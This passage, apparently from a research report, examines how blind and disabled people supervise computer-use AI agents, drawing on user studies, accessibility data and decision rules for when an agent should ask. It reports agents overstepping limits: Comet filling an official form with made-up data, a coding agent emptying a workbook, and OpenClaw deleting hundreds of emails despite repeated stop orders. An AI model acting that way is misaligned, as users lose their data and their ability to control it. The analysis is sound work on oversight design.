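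In the interviews, participants often wanted the agent to help with a task without doing all of it. "I may not want it to do the whole task for me," one woman said. Participants wanted the agent to explain what a chart showed, how a dialog was organized or which settings were relevant before anyone acted on the screen. They could then decide whether to go on alone, ask for directions or hand the task over.

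They also wanted help when they got stuck partway through a task they were doing themselves. The agent might tell them where they were, what had just changed or where a hidden control was, and then let them continue. This help takes no authority away from the user, and an agent that can already read the screen has most of the information it needs.

When the agent did act, participants wanted it to state its assumptions, ask for missing details and get their agreement before any step that was hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing a setting. Apple's participants and the Virginia Tech students wanted much the same. Blind users have an additional reason to want the agent to ask first, because its question may be their only sign that it has reached such a step.

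Finally, participants wanted to learn from the agent. One beginner said that if the agent explained how an application was organized and guided him through it, he could do the task himself next time. But he and the others were happy to hand over tedious or technical jobs, such as formatting documents, installing add-ons and configuring the screen reader.

### Choosing from what the agent reads out

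Online shopping is particularly hard with a screen reader because so much of the information is in photographs. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) had 12 Korean adults, all blind or with very little sight, shop by voice for 50 minutes each. To avoid speech-recognition errors, a researcher typed in what participants said, and Operator browsed Naver Shopping, a Korean site. An hour-long interview followed.

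Participants asked for information that no screen reader could have given them, including which colors went together, what was in fashion, what impression a garment made, and exact descriptions such as "melange gray". All 12 asked for popular products and summaries of reviews, which partly replaced what sighted shoppers learn by looking at other people.

But speech limited them to comparing about three products at a time, fewer than the five that earlier research on voice interfaces had suggested. They wanted to hear the name, price and rating first. Many also found it hard to ask open questions and preferred the agent to list their options, such as the kinds of jeans available. These preferences are sensible, but they give the agent a good deal of influence. If a search returns 200 pairs of jeans and the agent reads out three, the shopper may never learn why it left out the other 197.

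Speech also leaves no record to review, so participants repeatedly asked the agent to double-check a product before it went into the cart. They knew it was a problem that the answer came from the same system that had chosen the product, and worried that the agent might invent or misread a detail they couldn't check. They were also uneasy about letting it handle payment, which the study did not include. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that all 12 participants had lost their sight after birth. People who have never seen colors may want quite different descriptions.

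Even a little sight can make an agent easier to follow. In late May 2026, Colazzo and Anzillotti observed a 31-year-old computer engineer who is blind in one eye and has less than a twentieth of normal vision in the other (*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, 2026). He tried the voice mode of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. He had to find and configure a product in an online shop, then fill in a form on a public administration website.

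He liked how fluid the conversation was and how readily Comet gave more or less detail, but it made no sound while it was working. He could tell that it had not stalled because he could make out a colored animation around the page and knew that such models can be slow. A person with no sight would have had no cue from Comet that it was still working. Comet also entered made-up data in the official form without asking him to confirm it, and in the shop it chose an option for him without telling him he had a choice.

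The session shows that Comet, a commercial browser, was still making unannounced choices about a year after Peng and colleagues had described the problem, but one session with one expert cannot show how often this happens. The engineer remained optimistic and thought further work with users could fix these faults.

### An assistant that guides and does not act

AskEase, which Chen, Qiu and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, leaves every action to the user. It is an add-on for NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. When the user asks a question or signals that she is stuck, AskEase collects a screenshot, the position of the keyboard focus, the screen reader's recent output and the conversation so far. It then tells her, one step at a time, which keys to press and which controls to use, referring to the controls by name. She can move back and forth between steps without leaving the program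 she is using.

Twelve screen reader users tried AskEase on unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. Each person attempted two tasks with AskEase and two with their usual tools, and had 20 minutes for each pair. On average, they completed 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 without it. They also rated their effort and frustration about 1.5 points lower with AskEase on a seven-point scale.

The comparison was mostly with other forms of advice, since eight people had used chatbots and three had searched for tutorials. The instructions they found often involved clicking or relied on screenshots. The result therefore shows that advice works better when it fits the screen reader and the current screen, but it cannot show that guidance works better than delegation.

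Only one participant can be used to compare AskEase with delegating the tasks to an agent. He was a developer who usually used a coding agent, and it completed both Excel tasks in just under eight minutes without his opening Excel. The fastest participant using AskEase needed more than 14 minutes, and the developer completed only one task with it in the 20 minutes allowed. But while working, the coding agent turned his workbook into an empty file, and he could continue only after duplicating the file by hand. A less experienced user might not have known what had happened or how to recover.

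Guidance can be wrong too. AskEase recommended a shortcut that another program was already using, and in a separate test it described Chrome menus that do not exist. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) heard complaints about similar errors from 14 blind people who had asked chatbots for help with their computers. Nine of them wanted the chatbot to flag uncertain answers.

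Users can usually notice these mistakes, however. A user who is directed to a menu that does not exist will not find it and will know that something is wrong, but gets no such warning from a made-up entry in a form. Some wrong directions are also hard to notice. AskEase also gave one participant an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell, and a formula like that can produce a believable number.

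### Independence gained and lost

An imperfect agent is often no worse than what disabled users would otherwise rely on. In the week-long browser study, people working with a screen reader alone completed only a quarter of the tasks they were later asked about. Several AskEase participants said they had often relied on other people and hoped to do so less. If a button cannot be reached by keyboard, even the best instructions will not help a blind person press it, but an agent that can click it may let them finish the task alone.

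But independence includes being able to check the result and take responsibility for it. If a blind accountant has an agent prepare a workbook and then needs a colleague to look it over, she still depends on the colleague, only later in the process. If she sends the workbook unchecked, she depends on the agent and is responsible for its mistakes.

Whether delegation is worthwhile depends partly on how long it takes to check the result. Let S be the time a task takes by screen reader, A the time the agent takes, C the time needed to check the result, and p the probability that the agent is right. If the user catches every error and redoes the failed tasks herself, delegation takes A + C + (1 − p)S on average. It saves time only if C is less than pS − A. Peng and colleagues reported 217 seconds by screen reader, 42 seconds for the agent and a 40% success rate, which leaves her about 45 seconds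 for each check. With the same times and an agent that is right 90% of the time, she has about two and a half minutes.

These are rough figures from four people and an older agent, and a second attempt with a screen reader would not always succeed. They still show that an agent can become more useful to a blind person by making fewer errors or by making its errors quicker to find. The calculation does not apply to sending an email or making a payment, which she has to check before the agent acts.

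How long a check takes depends on the task. A blind user can open her calendar and hear a new appointment in a few seconds, so she gives up little independence by delegating that task. She cannot judge the layout of a poster or the color of a coat in the same way. She can ask a second AI model, as Peng and colleagues' agent allowed, which is better than asking the first model twice. But the second model may also misread the picture, and she would not know.

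Blind people shouldn't always have to supervise or learn the tasks they delegate, since sighted people delegate plenty of work that they never learn to do. One participant in the comparison of agents was comfortable letting the agent proceed by itself, but he said others might want it to pause more often and wanted users to be able to set this themselves. The evidence supports giving users that choice, along with a way to check the result that doesn't rely solely on the agent's own report.

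### People with motor or cognitive disabilities

There is very little evidence on other disabilities. There appears to be no published study in which people with motor or cognitive disabilities used a computer-use agent on their own tasks. Peng and colleagues left both groups to future work, suggesting adjustable controls for people with motor impairments and simpler text for people with cognitive disabilities.

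Agents could reduce the physical effort of using a computer for people with motor impairments. *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control* explains that people with more severe impairments can generally use only devices that accept fewer and coarser commands. Selecting items with a switch can be slow and tiring when a task requires many selections, according to *Bio-Inspired Gaze and Neural Command Fusion for Assistive Smartphone Interaction*, and fatigue, noise or a speech impairment can rule out voice control. For these users, one instruction to sort 40 invoices could replace hundreds of laborious movements.

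The closest research improves people's direct control of a computer and does not involve delegation. A man known as T15 used to operate his computer with a head-controlled mouse or with help from a carer or relative. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, he uses a brain implant to move the cursor and click, which lets him browse Netflix and play a word game. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* shows him searching Wikipedia 874 days after the implant operation. Direct control has value in itself for activities like the word game, which people are unlikely to want an agent to play for them.

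Many people with motor impairments can see the screen, so they could notice a mistake that a blind user would miss, but they may struggle to react in time. A stop button is of little use to someone who needs ten seconds to reach it, and answering a dozen permission prompts could take more effort than the agent saves. These expectations are reasonable, but researchers would need to test them with people who have motor impairments.

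Even the related research on cognitive disabilities does not address agents that operate a computer. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a paper on AI agents in the home, describes earlier work in which AI helped people with ADHD by breaking tasks into smaller steps and reducing distractions. It also mentions the risk of over-dependence and the need to withdraw support gradually. A person who has trouble keeping a long plan in mind might benefit greatly from an agent that carries it out, yet find a 150-step account of its actions impossible to use. A short summary would be easier to follow, but the user would have to take more on trust.

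## Can an agent work in a way that a screen reader user can follow?

Blind participants in the three-week OLLA study wanted to understand a screen before an agent acted on it. They also need a way to follow what the agent does while it acts. A screen reader user mostly follows a program through the keyboard focus, which marks the control that will receive the next keystroke. When the focus moves, the screen reader speaks the new control's name, role and state, such as "Send, button". It can also speak changes elsewhere on the screen, but only if the program reports them.

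### Clicking a position or pressing a named control

Many agents act by choosing a point on a screenshot and outputting something like "click at 812, 440". Suppose the bookkeeper is blind and the agent clicks "Send" this way. The click may move her keyboard focus to another window, so that her next keystroke does something she did not intend. Or the focus may stay where it was, and the email is sent without her screen reader announcing anything.

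An agent can instead act on a named control. It finds a button called "Send" in the accessibility tree and tells the program to press it, often without moving the pointer or the focus. Because the agent has the button's name before it acts, it can speak "Send, reminder to Hartley Ltd", wait a moment, and cancel if the user presses a stop key. Developers have to build in these steps, because an agent that presses named controls silently is as hard to follow as one that clicks.

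A model that clicks by position can describe its click in words, but if it has mistaken "Send" for "Save draft", the description will contain the same mistake. The button's name in the accessibility tree comes from the application, so it gives a screen reader user a partly independent way to check the click.

Software can also use the tree to find the element at a given position. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, did this for clicks in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded tasks on Android phones. They took the innermost element at each position and, if it was not clickable, moved outward to the nearest one that was. This matched 99.92% of clicks to an element, but for 18.42% of the matched clicks, neither the element nor any element containing it was marked as clickable.

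The user and the agent may also have to share keyboard focus. A sighted person can look around the screen without disturbing the agent, but a screen reader user often has to move the focus to explore. If the agent is typing at that moment, its text can end up in the wrong field. An agent that presses controls directly leaves the keyboard free for the user.

### Where the names are missing

A named control is only useful if a developer has named it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often this happens in AndroidControl, which dates from 2024, and in Rico, an older collection of Android screens from 2017. Researchers use both to build agents. By their rule, a visible element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. They then calculated the share of these elements that had one:

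| Elements that need a description | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls, such as text fields and switches | 2.20% | 27.21% |

AndroidControl covers a narrower and probably better-maintained set of apps, so the figures do not show that apps improved. The figures also somewhat understate coverage, because the tree does not distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones. Screen readers can speak the hint text in an empty field, but counting hints raises the newer figure for input controls only to 30.99%. Desktop programs may be better or worse than these phone apps.

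When a switch has no name in the accessibility tree, a blind person's screen reader announces only that it is a switch, and an agent that reads the tree gets no more information. But the agent can also look at a screenshot, so it may be able to operate a control that the screen reader cannot name. The user then depends on the model's description of what it pressed.

Builders of agents disagree about how far to rely on the accessibility tree. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, concentrates on screenshots, as OS-Omni does. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests data-science work, gives agents both screenshots and the tree in its main experiments and reports that the combination makes their actions more precise and robust. Even *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent built on accessibility interfaces, reports that some names are wrong or out of date and that some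 actions do not work reliably. Reading the tree also takes time, which is one of several drawbacks of making an agent's actions easy to follow.

An agent should use named controls where they exist, click by position elsewhere, and tell the user which it is doing. If the bookkeeper heard "unnamed button, looks like a paper plane", she would know that the model was guessing. Better labels would help her with or without an agent. One blind participant in Peng and colleagues' study said that an interface accessible to screen reader users is probably easier for AI to navigate too.

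### Making an agent work by keyboard

An agent could also be easier to follow if it worked as a blind person does, with the keyboard alone. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) records how blind, low-vision and sighted people use a computer, then tests agents under similar restrictions. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each attempted 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as bookmarking a page, making a chart in Excel or putting a screen recording into PowerPoint. The dataset contains 40.4 hours of activity and 158,325 events, including keystrokes, clicks and window changes.

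Sighted participants averaged 52 mouse actions and 21 keyboard actions per task, while blind and low-vision participants averaged 179 keyboard actions and did not use the mouse. About 72% of the blind and low-vision participants' keystrokes only moved them around the interface. Switching programs often reset their place, so they had to work out where they were. They also waited for the screen reader to finish speaking and often repeated an action to confirm its result, which made them slower but prevented mistakes.

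Some participants stepped through controls one by one, while others jumped with shortcuts or went through menus. On one web task, a participant who searched the page took 237 seconds and 64 actions, while another who moved in small steps took 77 seconds and 77 actions. An agent that copied one of these styles would still be unfamiliar to many blind users.

The researchers gave the same tasks to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, under three conditions. In the first, the agent had a mouse, a keyboard and the full screen. In the second, it had only the keyboard, while the screen reader NVDA ran in the background. In the third, it had both input devices but saw the screen through a window magnified to 150%. The agent could take up to 50 steps in the first condition and 100 in the others.

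| Who did the tasks | Success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | about 85% | 211 seconds |
| Claude, mouse and keyboard | 78.33% | 325 seconds |
| Claude, keyboard only | 41.67% | 651 seconds |
| Claude, magnified view | 28.33% | 1,072 seconds |
| Qwen, mouse and keyboard | 20% | 135 seconds |
| Qwen, keyboard only | 0% | 585 seconds |
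| Qwen, magnified view | 0% | 257 seconds |

The eight blind and low-vision participants completed about twice as many tasks as Claude did with the keyboard alone, so most of the tasks were possible without a mouse. But all eight failed to record a selected part of the screen, which required complex shortcuts they did not know, while all eight sighted participants did it by dragging.

Claude's keyboard-only success rate fell to 17% on tasks that mostly spanned several programs and 8% on media tasks. It often lost track of the focus after a dialog opened and went on sending commands to the wrong window. After an error, it tended to restart a long sequence of steps, whereas the blind participants usually repaired the last step. Sometimes it found the right document and stopped without finishing the task. Qwen kept switching between windows with Alt+Tab and never identified the program it needed.

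Magnification caused different problems. The control Claude needed was often just outside the visible area, and Claude could not work out which way to move. Qwen was looking at an enlarged part of the screen but gave positions for the full screen, so its clicks missed. In all three conditions, agents sometimes did every step except the last, which was to press "Save" or "Apply".

The keyboard-only condition did not fully test working by screen reader. The agent saw screenshots but had no access to NVDA's speech or the accessibility tree. It lacked the information a blind person uses to find the focus, which may explain many of its errors. A list of useful shortcuts helped only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better in every condition.

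The results are a good reason not to make an agent imitate a blind user's keystrokes just so that she can follow its work. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did not test agents that use named controls, so the results do not show that this approach makes agents less successful. An agent can press a control directly and tell the user what it pressed. Keystrokes matter more when the user wants to learn the task and repeat it herself. The study's blind and low-vision participants wanted an agent to support their own ways of working and to narrate its actions in language suited to a screen reader.

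### Following a coding assistant by ear

Narration can fail too, even in software that developers have worked to make accessible. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), part of the group behind AskEase, studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 of them totally blind. They learned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and spent about an hour on a programming task with it. For the next two weeks, they used it in their ordinary work and kept a diary. Fifteen returned for a final interview.

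In agent mode, Copilot could edit files and run commands by itself. While it worked, the system repeatedly announced "Working" and "Progress". When it needed permission to run a command, it announced that action was required, then went back to announcing "Progress". Participants could not tell whether the assistant was busy or waiting for them. One participant called the researcher "my accessibility feature" after the researcher had repeatedly explained what was happening.

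A single fixed level of narration would not have suited all the participants. Some wanted more detail, such as whether the assistant was running code or fixing an error. Others found the announcements intrusive. One was trying to read text that had already arrived, but the announcement "Progress" kept interrupting him, and he had to go back and hear the same sentence again. Another left Copilot running while he did other work and wanted to hear from it only when it needed him.

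Keyboard focus also caused trouble. One participant accidentally pressed a shortcut that moved her out of the chat box and typed her message into an open file. Some shortcuts did different things in different places. For example, Ctrl+Enter accepted a change in the chat panel but opened a list of suggestions in the editor. In another case, Copilot displayed a success message while the terminal, a separate panel for commands, showed an error. The participant did not notice the error until the interviewer pointed it out.

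Participants spent an average of 11.7 minutes of the session reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity. Copilot put the results of several rounds of work into one long reply, and one participant asked for headings so he could find the latest changes. Many preferred a plain-text view they could read with the arrow keys. This view opened with the focus at the top and returned them to the chat box when they closed it, but it sometimes left out which files had changed, and they had to refresh it by hand.

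Participants still found the assistant useful, especially for designing visual interfaces, which many had struggled to do alone. But they were experienced computer users supervising an agent that worked mainly with text. A blind person following an agent as it worked in a mail program and a set of folders would probably face more window changes and have fewer readable records of what happened.

### Pausing where the user has a choice

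A user who cannot follow every step may still be able to follow the important ones. Morae, the browser agent that Peng and colleagues built after their week-long field study, pauses when a task involves a choice the user has not made.

Before each step, Morae's model takes the user's request, the current page and the actions so far, and writes itself questions about what might be unclear. It may ask whether several items fit the request or whether the user left out a necessary detail. It can answer yes or no, or decide that a question is unanswerable or unimportant and go on. The researchers write A = 1 if any answer is yes, and I = 1 if the agent has recorded enough information for the user to make a decision. Morae then chooses what to do:

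- If there are actions it must take before it can judge the choice, it takes them first.
- If A = 1 and I = 0, it gathers more information.
- If A = 1 and I = 1, it pauses and asks the user.
- If A = 0, it continues.

When asked to buy the cheapest sparkling water, Morae first sorts the products by price. If several share the lowest price, it collects their flavors and ratings, then plays a sound and shows a form with the options under headings. The user chooses one, and the agent resumes. Morae runs in her own browser and works mainly from the page's structure, so she can also inspect the page with her screen reader.

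The researchers tested it on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. In that half, an agent succeeded only if it paused at the step human annotators had chosen. In the other half, it had to finish without pausing. In the table, precision is the share of an agent's pauses that came at the right step, and recall is the share of required pauses that it made at the right step.

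| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions at every step, without planning | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Morae was better than Operator at noticing choices but worse at tasks that had none. Its overall success rate was 55.2% against Operator's 53.1%, but this lead depended on the even split between the two kinds of task. In the field study, about 32% of the feasible requests involved an unstated choice. With that mix, the same success rates on each kind of task would give Morae about 51% overall and Operator 54%. A blind user might still prefer Morae, because an unnecessary question takes her a little time, while a silent guess may leave her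 with something she did not want.

Ten blind or low-vision people compared Morae with Operator. They completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences when using Morae. They also took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds per task compared with 87, mainly because it gave them decisions to make. One participant wanted Morae to show how confident it was in the options it suggested.

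The test tasks came from the same four people whose requests had shaped Morae's design, although the researchers kept the design and test examples separate. All the tasks were on websites, and few involved more than one decision. A request to sort 40 invoices could raise a dozen questions, and nobody has shown that Morae would handle them well. Morae still missed three in ten of the pauses it should have made.

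### What a screen reader user needs from the design

These studies support four requirements for an agent that a blind person can supervise. None of the researchers tested all four together, and the need for a stop key in particular is inferred from participants' problems with focus and shortcuts.

The agent should leave the user's focus where it is unless she has agreed to let the agent move it. When the agent asks a question or hands over control, it should move the focus to the relevant control and speak the control's name and the window it is in. After she answers, the agent should return the focus to where it was. For someone using a magnifier, the enlarged area should follow the focus.

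The bookkeeper should be able to choose how much the agent says. She might want to hear every action the first time it sends reminders, one line per client the next time, and later only questions and errors. Whatever the setting, "waiting for you" must sound different from "working", and a request for her decision should remain available until she answers. A key that repeats the current status would let her catch up after missing an announcement. Routine messages should not interrupt her while she is reading.

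The stop key should work in every window, even when the focus is lost or a dialog is open, and it should not clash with the screen reader's own commands. It has to stop the agent's software without waiting for the model to interpret the request. The agent should then say which action it last completed, whether anything is still running, and where the focus is. For the bookkeeper, "Stopped after reminder 3 of 12" would be much more informative than "Stopped".

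When the task ends, the agent should provide a summary that she can navigate by heading. For the invoices, the headings might be "Needs your attention", "Choices I made", "Reminders sent" and "Invoices filed", with the number of items in each. She could jump to the choices without listening to 40 file names. Each entry should name the file or recipient and link to the document or message, so she can check it with her screen reader.

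## When should the agent stop and ask?

The bookkeeper also needs some control before the agent sends a reminder email, because a summary at the end of the task cannot recall one that went to the wrong person. Several controls are possible, and each applies at a different point in the task.

### Before the agent starts

The earliest control is a limit that the user, her employer or the software maker sets in advance. The bookkeeper could give the agent access to only the invoice and client folders, or let it save email drafts but not send them. If software enforces the limit, it holds even when the model misreads a name or follows an instruction planted in an invoice. But the limit cannot prevent mistakes within what it allows, because filing an invoice in the wrong client's folder takes the same access as filing it in the right one.

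People who set limits must also decide before they know what will come up. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people without a software background handle this. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review the actions for them. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

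The group with rules had the least protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but setting them up took time, and total time was not reliably lower.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's approval and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants rarely set firm limits, so the experiment is weak evidence against them. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes either, since a person can welcome an action she did not request, and no participant's own mail or money was at risk.

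A firm rule also works only if the software recognizes the actions it covers. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model uses each tool's name and description to sort it by its likely consequences, and the program then applies the strictest matching rule. The model agreed with human annotators about the main type of action for 90% of 100 new tools, many of them deliberately difficult. If the model mistook a tool that deletes files for a harmless one, a "never delete" rule would not stop that tool.

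In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take and waits for approval. The bookkeeper might notice that it plans to remind every client, when only 12 have overdue bills. But the plan "email the 12 overdue clients" would look correct even if the agent later picked a wrong address. A plan can also go out of date when something unexpected appears on the screen, so the agent needs to ask her again if it departs from what she approved.

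### While the agent works

A permission prompt appears after the agent has chosen the recipient and written the text, so a bookkeeper can stop a misdirected reminder if she notices the wrong name. The prompt doesn't help if she approves it out of habit or if it omits the detail that is wrong. Software can require a prompt before every outgoing email. If the model determines when a prompt appears, an error it has not detected is unlikely to trigger one.

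During a pause, the user can look at the work and correct the instructions before the agent continues. The agent may pause by itself, as Morae does when it finds a choice the instructions don't mention. Otherwise the user has to notice that something is wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried nine agents. The few that paused did so because they could not continue, for example because they needed a password, and not to check whether their work was right. Six of the eight people they interviewed said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control.

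A takeover lets the user enter a password or choose the recipient herself, so the agent cannot get that step wrong. However, she has to work out how far the agent has got, and the agent has to detect what she changed. If it resumes from an outdated record, it may send a reminder she has already sent.

An emergency stop ends the run and must work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. If an agent is sending 12 reminders, stopping it after the third prevents the other nine but doesn't recall the three already sent. If an agent moves 40 files with a single command, the stop may come too late.

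### An agent that kept deleting email

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how she had been unable to stop an agent from her phone. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Virginia Tech students used, which was running on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting messages anyway. She told it to stop twice, in different words, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

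Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the agent's software condenses the earlier part, which can lose details. She said the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction to wait. If she is right, testing on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem.

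Her explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from her. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarizes TechCrunch's report, describes the screenshots she posted of the ignored stop messages and presents the compaction explanation as her belief. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempt to delete emails, a more cautious account than the headlines gave. Yue said she had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive but might have missed one.

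Her instruction to wait was only in the conversation, so it could restrain the agent only while it remained in the model's context. If the agent had been given read-only access to her mail, or if software had held each deletion for her approval, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after the instruction was lost. The agent later apologized and saved a rule to get approval in future. That rule would survive compaction, but it would work only if the model followed it.

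The stop messages may have failed for a related reason. OpenClaw ends a run when the whole message is a recognized stop phrase. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" was one, and within days of her post, OpenClaw's developers added others, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that". By default, the software passes any other message to the model as further guidance, which the model receives only after the tools already running have finished. If Yue's wording was not yet on the list, her orders would have reached the agent as guidance instead of ending the run. That would fit her account, although the press reports do not establish it.

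OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 English phrases for stopping a run, but "stop deleting my email" is not one of them. Under the same instructions, users must ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, so stopping those still requires the agent's help. A frightened user should not have to remember the right words. A stop button on her phone that halted both the agent and everything it had started would be safer.

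### Act, ask or do nothing

An agent that asks before every action would rarely need an emergency stop, but it would save little work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, treated the choice between acting and asking as a decision under uncertainty. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was responding to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes and wanted to combine the strengths of both approaches. His program LookOut read each message a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

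In his notation, G is the user's goal, E is the evidence, and p(G|E) is the probability that she has the goal given the evidence. A utility, u, measures how good an outcome is for her on a scale from 0 to 1. A stands for acting, ¬A for not acting, D for asking (dialog), and ¬G for her not having the goal. The expected utilities of the three options are:

- Act: p(G|E) × u(A,G) + [1 − p(G|E)] × u(A,¬G)
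- Do nothing: p(G|E) × u(¬A,G) + [1 − p(G|E)] × u(¬A,¬G)
- Ask: p(G|E) × u(D,G) + [1 − p(G|E)] × u(D,¬G)

The program should choose the option with the highest expected value. In an invented example, acting when the user wants it and doing nothing when she does not are each worth 1, an unwanted action is worth 0, and failing to help is worth 0.5. Asking is worth 0.9 in either case because it takes a little of her attention. If p(G|E) is the probability that she wants the action given the evidence, the expected value of acting is p(G|E) and that of doing nothing is 1 − 0.5 × p(G|E). The program should therefore do nothing when the probability is below 20%, act when it is above 90%, and ask in between. If an unwanted action were only a minor nuisance, worth 0.6, the program could act without asking once the probability passed 75%.

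These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act more readily. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. If LookOut could not find a definite time in a message, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A computer-use agent can similarly save a reminder as a draft.

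LookOut's questions were easier to answer than most permission prompts because they were about what the user wanted, which the user already knew. Before approving an email to Hartley Ltd, the bookkeeper has to check whether the address and the debt are right, and she may approve a mistake. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, because an appointment only took effect once the user saved it.

### A simplified rule for the next action

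A simpler rule, which is not Horvitz's own, takes the user's mistakes into account. Let p be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, d the chance that the user catches the error if asked, L the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays c, and the errors she misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

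**p × d × L > c**

The rule assumes that the bookkeeper never refuses a correct action and that an error she refuses causes no further loss. The figures below are invented, and L and c are in minutes of her time. A prompt takes her 0.1 minute, or six seconds.

| Next action | p | d | L | p × d × L | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 0.05 | 0.8 | 60 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Move a file | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | No |
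| Send a reminder, with a prompt she barely reads | 0.05 | 0.03 | 60 | 0.09 | No |

Prompts for all 12 reminders would take 1.2 minutes to answer and save 28.8 minutes on average. Prompts for all 40 file moves would take four minutes and save less than one. The unnecessary prompts could do further harm if she was used to clicking "allow" by the time the emails came up. Answering a prompt takes longer for someone who needs a screen reader or a switch, but a prompt before a reminder would still be worthwhile if it took two minutes.

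In the last row, each reminder still carries an expected loss of three minutes, and a prompt that catches 3% of errors prevents almost none of it. Rather than let the agent send the email unchecked, the bookkeeper would need another control, such as limiting the agent to drafts or using a prompt that makes errors easier to catch.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a person can approve or reject an action without understanding anything about it, and that an agent should give a checkable condition under which it would have decided differently. For example, a prompt might read, "Remind Hartley Ltd because invoice 217 is 30 days overdue. I would not send this if the bank record showed a payment." The bookkeeper could then check the bank record. Lumbroso supports his proposal with case studies from his own work, not a controlled test, so we don't know how much it would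 raise d.

### Estimating the risk

An agent's designers rarely know p for a particular action. Benchmarks usually report success on whole tasks, and reliability varies from one program to another. The model's confidence can also be misleading. If it has mixed up two clients with the same surname, its confidence in the wrong address may be as high as it would be in the right one. And if an attacker has hidden an instruction in an invoice, past error rates are a poor guide to what the agent will do next.

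L is often just as uncertain. The bookkeeper may need only an hour to apologize for a misdirected reminder, but could lose both clients if the message tells one about the other's debts. The agent may not know that the two firms are competitors. The rule also counts only the bookkeeper's time, although the client whose debts the message revealed would bear part of the harm.

Rough estimates are enough in the clearest cases. With the values of d and c from the first two rows, the agent should ask about a reminder if its chance of being wrong is above about 0.2%, but about a file move only if that chance is above 25%. Cases between these two are harder, such as changing an appointment that other people can see. A designer who cannot estimate p and L for each action can still ask whether the user can reverse it and whether it affects anyone else. Those two questions are enough to distinguish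 the reminder from the file move.

The rule also treats each action separately, although errors in a long task often have a common cause. If the agent has misread a column in the client list, all 12 reminders may go to the wrong people, and checking the first one carefully could prevent the other 11 mistakes. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that places confirmation points across a whole task. They had seen that people who found an error usually diagnosed it, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The model balances the time spent on extra checks against the time needed to redo work.

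In the experiment, 48 people supervised agents both with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 people preferred them. This is good evidence for checking before the end when a task can be redone. The model minimizes time, so it is less suited to deciding whether the agent should ask before sending an email, which it cannot take back.

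### How practitioners decide

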